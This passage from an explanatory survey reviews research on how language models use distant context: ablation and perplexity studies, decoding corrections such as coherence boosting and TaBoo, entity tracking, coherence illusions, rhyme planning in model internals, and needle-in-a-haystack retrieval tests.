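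Not all of the 80 to 100 tokens are decisive, however. Vakilian and colleagues also used a stricter test, adapted from work by Fang and colleagues. A token counts as dependent on long context only if its probability given the full text is at least 0.37 and at least 7.4 times its probability given only the last 32 tokens. They did not report how many tokens pass, but the error rates of a detector they checked against this test imply that about 5% did in excerpts of 100 to 1,000 tokens from government reports. At that rate, 20 tokens in a reply of 400 would pass.

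Twenty is still a lot if each one has to be right. Suppose a model gets each of them right 95% of the time, independently, and never errs elsewhere. It averages one mistake per reply, so 99.75% of its tokens are correct, but only 36% of its replies contain no mistakes ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). Real errors are not independent. A model that gets the tenant's name wrong once will probably repeat the error, so the share of replies without a mistake would be higher. Still, the calculation shows how a model can get almost every token right and make a mistake in most of its replies.

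### Earlier experiments that damaged the context

Researchers were already studying how much context language models use before transformers became the dominant architecture. They usually did this by ablation, removing or damaging part of the input and measuring how much worse the predictions got. They mostly reported the results as perplexity, $e^L$, where $L$ is the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

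In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues limited an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to different lengths of context and found that it used about 200 tokens. Beyond that, more text improved perplexity by only about 1%. Determiners such as *the* depended on just the last 10 tokens, while rare words benefited from more than 200.

They then shuffled all the words more than 50 tokens back instead of cutting them. This made no difference to the predictions, but replacing those words with words from elsewhere did. The network retained a rough record of which distant words had occurred, but not their order. Such a model could not track where Anna's key was, because "from the drawer to the coat" and "from the coat to the drawer" contain the same words.

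There is a problem with damaging text only at test time. A model that has never seen scrambled text may do badly because the input is strange, even if the scrambling removed nothing it could use. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, dealt with this by training a new transformer on each kind of damaged text. They compared its loss with that of a model trained with intact earlier text and that of a model trained with none:

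$$A = \frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

If $A$ is 0, the damage removed nothing the model could use, and if it is 1, the damaged text helped the model no more than having no text.

Each test altered a block of 512 tokens, and the figures are for predictions at least 256 tokens after it. Shuffling all the words in the block removed 84% of the usable information, so these transformers benefited from the order of distant words. Shuffling words only within groups of three removed 41%, and rearranging whole sentences removed 14%. Replacing the block with still earlier text from the same article removed 69%, which means the block supplied much more than the general topic. Deleting everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs slightly improved the predictions. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the reduced text made the model less prone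 to overfitting.

When they repeated the experiment the older way, on a model trained on intact text, deleting words made its predictions much worse. The older method can therefore exaggerate how much a model needs the removed information. That is unlikely to explain why shuffling made no difference to the LSTM, since strange input should make predictions worse. The difference in architecture is a better explanation. All these percentages are fractions of a small improvement, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%.

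*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a transformer built for long inputs, with a window of 8,192 tokens, on books published before 1919. Perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of context. Shuffling the earliest 6,000 tokens, or replacing them with a passage from another book, hardly changed perplexity. When the model had to pick the true continuation of a passage from six candidates, text beyond the last 2,000 tokens didn't help either.

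But words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, such as characters' names, became steadily easier to predict as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. In one novel, Sun and colleagues tested the model's prediction of the "V" in "Chapter V" by changing the previous heading, 2,300 tokens back, from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V". The loss on the "V" rose by more than 10 in natural logarithms, so its probability fell by a factor of over 20,000. This small counterfactual edit test showed that the model used text that far back, although its average score suggested that it did not.

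The model's design probably limited how much it could use distant text, because only the top two of its 22 layers could attend beyond a local window. Measurements by Scheibner and colleagues indicate that newer models benefit more from distant text on average.

### Why an average hides the failures

Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on a fact from far back in the text, and that a model gives this token a probability of 0.9 if it uses the fact and 0.01 if it doesn't. Ignoring the fact then raises the loss on that token by $\ln 90$, or about 4.5. Averaged over all 1,000 tokens, the increase is 0.0045, which raises perplexity by less than half a percent.

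Perplexity does miss such weaknesses in practice. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that LLaMA2, with a window of only 4,096 tokens, reached a perplexity comparable to that of models built for long texts. The long-context models' results did not follow their perplexity on most long-text comprehension tasks, such as question answering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites two other groups that found no correlation between perplexity on long texts and comprehension of them.

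Perplexity is informative when averaged over only the tokens that depend on context. The survey describes one such measure, LongPPL by Fang and colleagues, which does correlate with performance on long-context tasks.

### Amplifying what distant text adds

If a model has learned to give distant text too little weight, one might correct this while it writes, without any retraining. The idea is to compute two predictions for each token, $p_{\text{full}}$ from the whole context and $p_{\text{short}}$ from a shortened one, and to favour the tokens that the full context makes more likely:

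$$\tilde p(x) \propto p_{\text{full}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{full}}(x)}{p_{\text{short}}(x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to whatever the missing text contributed.

*Coherence boosting* (Malkin, Wang and Jojic, 2021) illustrates this with a short dialogue in which a speaker introduces herself as Natasha, is asked for her name again, and replies "My name is". Given the full dialogue, a small chat model assigns a probability of 1.9% to *Alex* and 1.7% to *Natasha*. Given only the last part, it assigns 0.0042% to *Natasha*. Including the earlier line therefore makes her name about 400 times as likely, but it still ranks second. Coherence boosting with $\alpha = 0.5$ raises *Natasha* to 20.5% and *Alex* to 2.2%.

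LAMBADA is a set of passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. The method raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters on LAMBADA from 57% to 74%. On 15 multiple-choice datasets, it raised average accuracy from 40% to 50% for the smallest GPT-2 and from 60% to 67% for GPT-3. In the multiple-choice tasks, the shortened context leaves out the passage or question, so the correction also penalises answers that are common phrases. Part of the gain on these tasks therefore has little to do with distance.

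Context-aware decoding uses the same formula, but the shortened context is the question without the user's document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, tested it on NQ-Swap, which pairs questions with documents that give another name in place of the true answer. A model that follows the document should give the new name. LLaMA-30B did so for 9.6% of the questions without the correction and 37.7% with it. The document was right next to the question, so recency reliance cannot explain the 9.6%. The model was repeating facts it had memorised in training, which is a third way to neglect the context, alongside recency reliance and response persistence.

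This correction does harm when memory and document agree, because the formula marks down a right answer that the model would have given without the document. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured the effect on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on passages that contradict what the model has memorised and lost 2.1 points on ordinary ones. Their own method makes two comparisons. One replaces the passage with an unrelated one, and the other replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it. Because the instruction matters mostly when passage and memory conflict, the method can strongly amplify the instruction's effect without doing much harm elsewhere. It gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones.

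TaBoo ("targeted boosting"), a method from Vakilian and colleagues, changes a model's prediction only where distant text seems to matter. It compares the prediction from the last 32 tokens with the one from the full text. If the Jensen-Shannon distance between them is small, it leaves the prediction unchanged. Otherwise, it multiplies the probability of each token that is more than 0.05 more probable with the full text by a constant, then rescales the distribution. This adds about 6–8% overhead at 6,000 tokens of context.

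They tested this on questions about long texts and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. TaBoo beat ordinary sampling in all eleven combinations of model and dataset in the main comparison. For Qwen2-7B, it raised the score on questions about stories from 33.6 to 38.5. For the newer Qwen3-8B, it raised the score on questions people had typed into Google from 27.1 to 32.9. Context-aware decoding, which corrects every token, lowered that score to 13.8.

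### What the gains say about underuse

If a model ignored everything but the recent text, the ratio of $p_{\text{full}}$ to $p_{\text{short}}$ would be 1 for every token, and the correction would do nothing. So when the shortened context leaves out only distant text, a gain from the correction is evidence against the pure momentum account, because the distant text must already have affected the prediction. The gain is also evidence that the model underuses distant text, since increasing its weight should not help a model that already weighted it properly.

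Some of the improvement may come from the correction making the output less random, which helps when there is one right answer. Vakilian and colleagues sampled five answers to each question. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, TaBoo raised Qwen2-7B's average score from 59.4 to 63.2, but the average score of the best of the five answers fell from 80.5 to 79.2. Ordinary sampling had already produced answers that good among its five attempts, and TaBoo made the model produce them more consistently. On LAMBADA, however, less randomness alone could not have changed any answer, because Whitammer and colleagues always took the most likely token.

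They also looked for underuse of earlier context in text that a model had written freely. They counted tokens that GPT-2 gave a probability of at least 20% with the full context but less than 5% with only the last 20 tokens. These made up 4.03% of the tokens in articles by people and 3.62% in GPT-2's own continuations, about a tenth fewer. Boosting raised the share to 3.95%. But lowering the temperature to 0.9 without boosting raised it to 4.15%, so the shortage came at least partly from the sampling settings.

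Larger models seem to need less correction. On LAMBADA, the best weight for counteracting the short context fell from 0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 for GPT-3, which is about 1,400 times as large. Training on instructions probably helps too. Shi and colleagues tested FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model with such training, and found that it already followed the altered document 73% of the time. The correction added only four points. FLAN-T5's training had included the original versions of these questions, however, which makes the comparison with LLaMA less reliable. The trend with size is also less clear on the multiple-choice tasks, where GPT-3 needed on average about as strong a correction as a GPT-2 model a hundredth of its size.

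## Do models keep track of a story and plan ahead?

A story makes it easy to find the few words that depend on earlier facts, such as the word for where Anna's key is now.

Keeping to a story's theme is weaker evidence of context tracking than getting such words right. Cavazza (2025), in *Large Language Models Preserve Semantic Isotopies in Story Continuations*, had five models continue 10,000 short stories and used GPT-4o to pick out the words that carried each story's main theme. The theme covered about as much of the continuation as of the opening. But a model relying on local momentum should also keep to the theme, because the openings averaged only 45 words and one sentence about a fishing trip makes another likely.

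### Objects that move

To follow a story, a model has to know where things are after someone moves them, an ability researchers call entity tracking. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tests this ability with stories that a program assembled from templates. A character tidies her room and moves things between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object that goes into one place to four objects and four places. In one story at the highest level, Sophia puts a pen in the bag, moves a ring from the box to the drawer, finds a photo there and puts it in the basket, and then moves a scarf from the basket to the box.

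The questions came in two formats. In the explicit format, people and models had to name where an object ended up. In the implicit format, people chose between two continuations, one where the character later takes the object from the right place and one where she takes it from a wrong place. For the models, Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities of the two continuations, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

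Forty-eight people took part, on the first four levels only. They had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer. Their accuracy fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth on explicit questions, and from 89.0% to 76.0% on implicit ones. These averages exclude anyone who scored below 50% in the relevant format, so they probably overstate people's accuracy slightly.

The models answered 550 questions in each format. On the implicit questions, the accuracy of Pythia, a family of open base models, rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, which is barely better than guessing, to 89.6% at 12 billion. It reached human accuracy at 410 million parameters. The small models, like people, lost accuracy as the stories became more complex, but Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, stayed near 100% at all five levels. Calling this better than human needs some care because people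 had to answer quickly after reading, while a transformer can attend to every word of the story as it answers.

The models seem to have learned most of this from text prediction alone. In OLMo 2, another open model family, training on instructions raised accuracy on the explicit questions by up to 52 percentage points. It did not improve accuracy on the implicit questions, and it lowered the smallest model's accuracy on them from 88.5% to 78.0%. The extra training apparently helped the models answer direct questions about where things were but did little to improve their ability to keep track of them.

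A model can't get such scores by always naming the last place mentioned. At the highest level, the four objects end up in four different places, so that rule would answer only one question in four correctly. For people, Drożdż and Heilbron found no significant effect of how recently the object had come up once they controlled for complexity.

A model also can't get the answers by guessing what usually goes where, for instance that keys are often in drawers. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the ordinary objects with nonsense words such as *pothlard*, and with improbable things such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the ordinary version, even though the models gave the nonsense stories probabilities at least $10^{17}$ times lower.

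However, the experiment doesn't test whether a model can keep track of a long story. Sophia's story is only about 70 words long, so a model limited to the last hundred tokens or so could read all of it. The recency control rules out a model that relies only on the last few words, but not a model that loses track of the story after a page.

A model could also use a shortcut that neither control rules out. In all eleven example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print for the explicit format, the last sentence to mention the object also gives its final place. A model could find that sentence and copy the place without working out where anything else was. It would need more than momentum to pick the right sentence out of several, but it wouldn't need to keep track of the whole room.

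### Why larger models had failed at boxes

Earlier results were much worse. In a 2023 experiment by Kim and Schuster, models read which objects were in which numbered boxes, then read instructions that moved the objects around, and finally had to complete a sentence about what one box contained. Drożdż and Heilbron report that models trained mainly on ordinary text failed entirely, even at 175 billion parameters. The first to succeed was GPT-3.5, which had been trained extensively on computer code. Later work by Kim and Schuster's group found that open models with 13 billion parameters could also do the task, but again only after training on a lot of code.

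Drożdż and Heilbron attribute the contrast to the artificial format. Following a list of instructions about Box 0 to Box 6 is more like running a program than reading, and most people would want pen and paper for it. That would also explain why training on code helped. They can't say whether models need training on code to follow a story, because the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 included code.

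It probably also matters whether the question asks where an object is or what a box contains. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with seven boxes. A peach starts in Box 1, one instruction puts a watch into Box 1, and another moves an apple there from Box 0. To complete "Box 1 contains the", a model has to gather the peach, the watch and the apple from three different sentences and leave out anything that an instruction has removed. The shortcut that works for Sophia's pen doesn't work here, because no single sentence contains the answer. The two results are therefore compatible, since small models can look up where one object went, but putting together the contents of a box takes a larger or differently trained model.

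### Stories that contradict themselves

A reader who follows a story should notice when it stops making sense. If a model doesn't respond to a contradiction, either it hasn't represented the contradiction or it has but fails to act on it.

Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, studied what psychologists call coherence illusions, in which a text seems to make sense because a word matches something irrelevant earlier on. They gave short Dutch texts from experiments on human readers to ten models, six trained for Dutch and four multilingual. In one text, Megan eats one piece of fruit from a bowl but not another. The next morning she "again" eats an apple, which makes sense only if the fruit she ate the first time was an apple.

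Takmaz and colleagues measured surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, which rises by one bit when a word's probability halves. The table gives the average surprisal of "an apple" after "again" over 36 texts of this kind, for GEITje, a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters, and for a Dutch version of GPT-Neo with 125 million.

| Megan ate | She did not eat | Does "again" fit? | GEITje | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
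| an apple | an apple | yes | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| an apple | a pear | yes | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| a pear | an apple | no | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| a pear | a pear | no | 17.4 | 13.3 |

The third row shows the illusion. Its text is as incoherent as the fourth row's, but the models give "an apple" a far higher probability because the text has mentioned an apple that Megan didn't eat. Eye-tracking shows a similar effect in people, who read the final sentence faster when it matches such a distractor. But simple repetition explains part of the models' difference between the two rows, since a word that has already occurred in a text becomes more probable whether or not it fits, and the fourth row doesn't mention an apple.

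The second and third rows make a cleaner comparison, because both texts mention one apple and one pear and differ only in which one Megan ate. A model that reacted only to the word would give nearly the same figure for both. GPT-Neo comes close to this, since it makes "an apple" less than twice as probable when she had eaten one. GEITje makes it about 15 times as probable. In a second experiment, with two people eating fruit, the factors were about 1.1 and 12. The small model is thus mostly sensitive to the keyword, while the larger one also keeps track of who ate what. (In the third row the apple is also the more recently mentioned fruit, so a preference for recent words would have pushed the other way.)

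To find where the failure lies, Takmaz and colleagues examined the internals of a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2 model. A probe trained to identify from the model's activations which of the four versions the model had been given was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That figure is the probe's best score on the test texts during training, so it somewhat overstates the probe's accuracy. Most of the errors confused the coherent versions with the illusion. When Takmaz and colleagues switched off 25 attention heads, the surprisal changed in the three versions that had mentioned an apple but not in the fourth. These heads apparently retrieve the earlier apple whether or not Megan ate it. In this model, then, the representation itself doesn't clearly separate the coherent versions from the illusion, and this carries over into the prediction.

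*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of failure. The study used 25 pairs of stories, 18 of them from a psychology experiment. The two stories in a pair are identical except for one passage near the middle. In the incoherent version, that passage conflicts with a later sentence. For example, the passage describes Mary as a strict vegetarian, and she then orders a cheeseburger.

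All six models in the experiment, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, assigned the critical sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version. Probes on their activations at the end of that sentence distinguished the two versions with 80% to 96% accuracy. De Langis and colleagues then asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B did best, averaging 6.47 for the coherent stories and 4.61 for the incoherent ones. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 6.63 and 6.61, although the probe had distinguished the versions from its activations with 80% accuracy. Of two models that reason in writing before answering, one rated incoherent stories more than a point lower and the other 0.2 lower. The reasoning also produced false alarms, such as treating a man's walks as possibly inconsistent with his doing other exercise.

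Here the model fails mostly at acting on the contradiction. But the comparison favours the probes, which De Langis and colleagues trained on labelled stories and applied at exactly the right sentence, while the model had to find the problem itself. The probes may also have detected surprise instead of contradiction, and surprising turns often make a story good.

By the last word of the story, the probes' accuracy had dropped to between 60% and 82%. The information may have faded, or it may have stayed at the position of the cheeseburger, where attention could still have retrieved it. Fading can't fully explain the poor ratings, because the probes were 82% accurate at the end for both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, yet the gap between Qwen's two ratings was less than half as large as Llama's.

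De Langis and colleagues also conclude that models detect a violated setting, such as faded jeans at a formal restaurant, more readily than a violated character trait, and suggest that the models rely on general knowledge of the world. Their perplexity figures support this only weakly. For Llama 3.1 70B, contradicting a trait raised perplexity from 6.3 to 11.7, and contradicting the setting raised it from 16.0 to 31.3. The second increase is larger in absolute terms, but perplexity is exponential, so ratios are the fairer comparison, and both increases are close to a doubling. The ratio was larger for traits in two of the six models. The probes did better on settings, but there were only ten setting stories.

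### What a model represents and what it uses

Probes alone can't show how a model keeps track of anything. If a probe can predict a fact about the story from the model's activations at some point in the text, those activations contain information about the fact, but the model may never use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers from the model's activations, although the task requires no planning.

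To test whether the model uses the information, researchers replace $h$ with a version that carries a different fact, or one with the fact erased, and check whether the output changes as it should. This intervention is in effect the counterfactual edit test applied inside the network.

Tang and colleagues used both methods on the boxes, mainly with CodeLlama-13B. They first tested whether the model keeps track of where every object is. For each of 100 objects, they trained a probe to predict which box held it from the activations at the end of "Box 1 contains the". For objects that the text had mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only had to tell whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model seems to gather what it needs once the question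 names a box, rather than keep a list of what is in every box.

The model also doesn't appear to work through the instructions one after another in its successive layers. If it did, a box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but Tang and colleagues found no such order. These are negative results from simple probes, which can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Still, they contrast with the results of Jin and Rinard, who trained a network on robot programs and could read the robot's position at each step from the network's activations. Tang and colleagues suspect that their model has less need for such a record because the text names every object it has to retrieve.

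The gathering works through a chain of attention heads. Earlier research had described it for boxes whose contents never change, and Tang and colleagues found that the model handles an added object in a similar way:

1. When the model reads that an object is in a box, heads in the early layers attach the object's position in the sequence to the box's number.
2. When the question names the box, other heads look back from that number to its earlier mention and pick up the position.
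3. Heads in the middle layers pass the position on to the last word of the question.
4. Heads in the later layers attend to the object at that position and make its name more probable.

Tang and colleagues confirmed through an intervention that the heads pass on an object's position, not its name. They took activations from a second text, with different objects in a different order, and inserted them at the last word of the question. The model then named the objects in the original text that were at the positions encoded in the inserted activations.

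Models handle the removal of an object less well. After someone takes the jar out of Box 2, the text still contains the word *jar*, so something has to stop the model from naming it. Tang and colleagues found a signal they call a remove tag. In the instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe could read the tag at both *jar* and the box number. Erasing it at *jar* made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model was therefore not using the tag at the box number, even though the probe could read it there.

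The tag that the model does use marks the jar but not the box it came from, so the model treats the jar as removed from every box. In the original test this always gives the right answer, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it should fail, and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out an object that was still in the box.

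| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction removes "the hat" from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and an instruction removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and the next puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is a little unfair, because the instruction might confuse a person too. The other two are ordinary. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag in the examples CodeLlama had got wrong, the model named the pill again in 73% of them but the peach in only 24%. Getting the peach right depends on the order of the two instructions, which erasing a tag can't supply. The larger model made all three mistakes less often and almost never lost track of the peach.

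This kind of mechanism only partly fits either side of the debate. It retrieves specific facts from anywhere in a short text, which local momentum can't do, and it usually gives the right answer. But it looks facts up only when they are needed, and it makes mistakes when the order of events matters or when two things share a name.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

So far the question has been whether models use what has already happened. A model that only continued from the preceding text should also not plan how its sentence will end. Rhyme is a convenient test of this because it constrains the last word of a line but not the first few. A model could write whatever sounds natural and look for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose a rhyme first and write the line to fit.

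The best-known evidence for planning is a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes in detail. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". They trained another network to break the model's activity down into features, patterns that each tend to go with a particular concept. Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

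When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the *rabbit* features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead, as *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts. They also suppressed both *rabbit* and *habit* and added a feature for *green*, one position at a time. This changed the predicted last word only when they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 other poems, adding a word in this way made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The earlier words in the line also changed to lead up to the new ending.

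Local momentum alone can't explain this result, because the intervention left the visible text unchanged and altered only what the model had prepared for several words later. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some of these features or the model does not always plan.

To see how common this is in other models, *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler technique called steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations. The paper reports that, across models, steering could change which rhyme a model later produced or which answer it gave to a question.

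A changed rhyme shows only part of what planning requires. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, from backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it. They tested both on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose *an* over *a*, it must already represent *accountant*. Only the largest model chose *an* reliably, in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote *a*. Suppressing the features for the planned word made correct uses of *an* less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the failures, which shows both forward and backward planning one word ahead.

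Couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme sound with those for another at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model ended its second line in the new sound about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second line the model wrote after this change and checked whether the remaining words led to the new rhyme better than the original line did. They did no better. In most cases, the model started the second line with little planning, then used attention to retrieve the sound from the end of the first line as it neared the rhyme. But in a few short phrases, such as "in the night", it had a specific word ready slightly earlier.

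*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a model's activations can contain information that has little effect on what the model writes. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break. In the largest models of all three families they tested, these activations contained clear information about the rhyme. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this redirected the new line to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did redirect these two models, so they kept using information from that word as they wrote the new line. The Gemma result comes from only five pairs of poems, and the success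 rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Size alone can't explain the difference between the models, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

Jacopin found no plan at the line break in four much smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected a word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme six words later did not change. The intervention was therefore strong, but its effect lasted only one token. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from another poem changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left them alone. Jacopin had to find his features differently from Lindsey and colleagues, and he reads the result as a limit on where such planning occurs, not as a refutation of their finding.

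Most of these open models handle a rhyme much as CodeLlama handles a box, by looking up the relevant earlier word when they need it. Firm evidence that a model commits to a rhyme at the line break comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B. This is evidence against the view that models plan only one word ahead, but it reveals little about whether they rely on recent text, because the planned word comes less than a line later, when the line break is still well within the last hundred tokens. There is even less evidence of planning in ordinary prose. When Ma and Rui tried to predict the word eight tokens ahead in general text, their probes did no better than guessing from how common each word is.

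All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and planning increased with size in the Qwen family, so current leading models may plan more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that rewarding complete answers in training may also encourage planning. In such training, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which it never does in pretraining, so failing to plan hurts its answers more.

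## How well do current models use information from far back?

The stories in which small models kept track of a pen or a ring were only about 70 words long. To test longer distances, researchers place information in a text of thousands of tokens, or even a million, and ask about it at the end. A good score is stronger evidence of context tracking when the model has to do more than find the right passage.

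### A single needle

The simplest version is the needle test. Godey and Artzi ran a typical one on models with 1.7 billion parameters that they had trained themselves:

1. They filled the context with 15 neutral sentences, repeated until the text was between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens long.
2. At one of eight evenly spaced depths, from the very start to the very end, they inserted a sentence giving a "special magic number", a random number of seven digits.
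3. They asked, "What is the special magic number?"
4. They counted the answer as correct if the number appeared in the model's next 16 tokens.

A random seven-digit number is almost impossible to guess, so a correct answer shows that the output depended on the needle. The test is in effect a very easy counterfactual edit test. The model with full attention and a hybrid both scored close to 100% at every depth in contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, the length used in training. A model that used only the most recent text could not have done this.

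However, the magic number never changes, and the text contains no other magic number that the model could confuse with it. A perfect score is therefore evidence that the model can retrieve a distant fact, but not that it would notice if a later sentence replaced the number.

### When a model cannot reach back

Godey and Artzi also trained a model that had only sliding-window layers, each covering the last 256 tokens. The model found the needle only within those 256 tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a needle at the second-to-last depth is about 150 tokens from the end, and the model found it. In a text of 2,000 tokens, the same depth is about 290 tokens from the end, and accuracy was zero. In a test, a hard limit on access shows up as reliable retrieval up to a certain distance and complete failure beyond it.

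The drop came at a shorter distance than the model's design required. Information can move up to 255 positions per layer, so across the model's 24 layers the number could in principle have travelled about 6,000 tokens. But the positions in between would have had to pass it on before the question showed that it was needed, and the model had evidently not learned to do that in training.

The full-attention model also failed on long texts. From 16,000 tokens on, four times the length used in training, it couldn't find the needle at any depth, even with a standard adjustment for longer texts. Beyond 8,000 tokens, the hybrid behaved like the sliding-window model, finding needles near the end and missing earlier ones. A nominally large window is therefore of little use if training hasn't prepared the model for texts that long.

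Recurrent models, which compress the past into a state of fixed size, have a limit that standard tests can miss. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compared three recurrent designs with transformers of the same size, up to 8 billion parameters, in 64 training runs. On standard tests of knowledge and common sense, recurrent models matched or beat the transformers. Allen-Zhu also gave each model a few short statements about when people were born, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for one of the birth years. With only 500 tokens of unrelated text, less than a page, every recurrent model scored below the transformers of its size.

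Conversations are full of ordinary facts like these. A magic number is the only one of its kind in the text, but several people have birth years, so the model has to connect the right year with the right name. A state that can support an 8-billion-parameter model surely has room for a handful of dates, so a lack of space is an unlikely explanation. According to Allen-Zhu, recurrent models learn to recall information from their input far more slowly than transformers do, which may be the real reason hybrids keep some attention layers.

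The leading commercial models also lose access to text when a job outgrows the context window. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model's window as a million tokens, which a long programming task can still fill. Products have usually dealt with this by having the model replace the conversation so far with a summary. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, points out that each summary can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. In OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. In such a system, a requirement from the first hour affects the final output only if the model wrote it down or finds it by searching. If the model misses the requirement,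 the cause may have nothing to do with how well it uses the text in its window.

### Why a high needle score can mislead

The magic number is easy to find for two reasons. In a text of 64,000 tokens, the same 15 filler sentences recur a few hundred times each, and the needle is the only sentence that occurs once. The question also repeats the needle's wording, so searching for the words "special magic number" is enough to find the answer.

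Godey and Artzi also gave their sliding-window model a copying mechanism, a second output that can point at any earlier token in the text and repeat it. This raised the model's average needle score from 14.3% to 99.4%, and the model found the number almost every time in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. But it did badly on BABILong, which hides a few plain sentences about people and objects in long texts and asks simple questions about them. It answered 49.6% of the questions correctly when given only the relevant sentences, and 8.4% when the text was 4,000 tokens long. The score of a full-attention model with the same copying mechanism fell much less, from 52.6% to 32.6%.

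The likely explanation is that the copying mechanism can reach the whole text while the rest of the network still has access to only 256 tokens. The model can find and repeat a string, but it can't use distant sentences to work out where somebody is. Judged by the needle test, this model would look better than the full-attention one, which found only about half of the needles over the same range of lengths.

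*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) gives a second reason for caution. Oskin used two older open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, without changing their weights. The models could attend to the last 8,192 tokens as usual. Oskin's system stored everything older and indexed its unusual words. When a question arrived, the system looked up the question's unusual words in the index and let the model attend to the stored sentences that contained them. If the model wrote another unusual word while answering, the system looked that up too.

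With little more than this word index, the models found 99 or 100 needles out of 100 in texts of up to a million tokens, although one of them was built for 32,000 tokens and the other for 128,000. Oskin also used RULER, a public benchmark of 13 long-context tasks. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.9 with ordinary full attention, 14.8 with only the last 8,192 tokens, and 70.8 with the index. The low middle figure shows that the benchmark does require distant text. But a model that receives only the sentences sharing a rare word with the question does as well as one that can attend to all 128,000 tokens, so a score of about 70 is weak evidence of anything more than looking up words. (Mistral-7B did lose something, scoring 67.8 with the index at 32,000 tokens and 75.5 with full attention.)

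### Needles that share no words with the question

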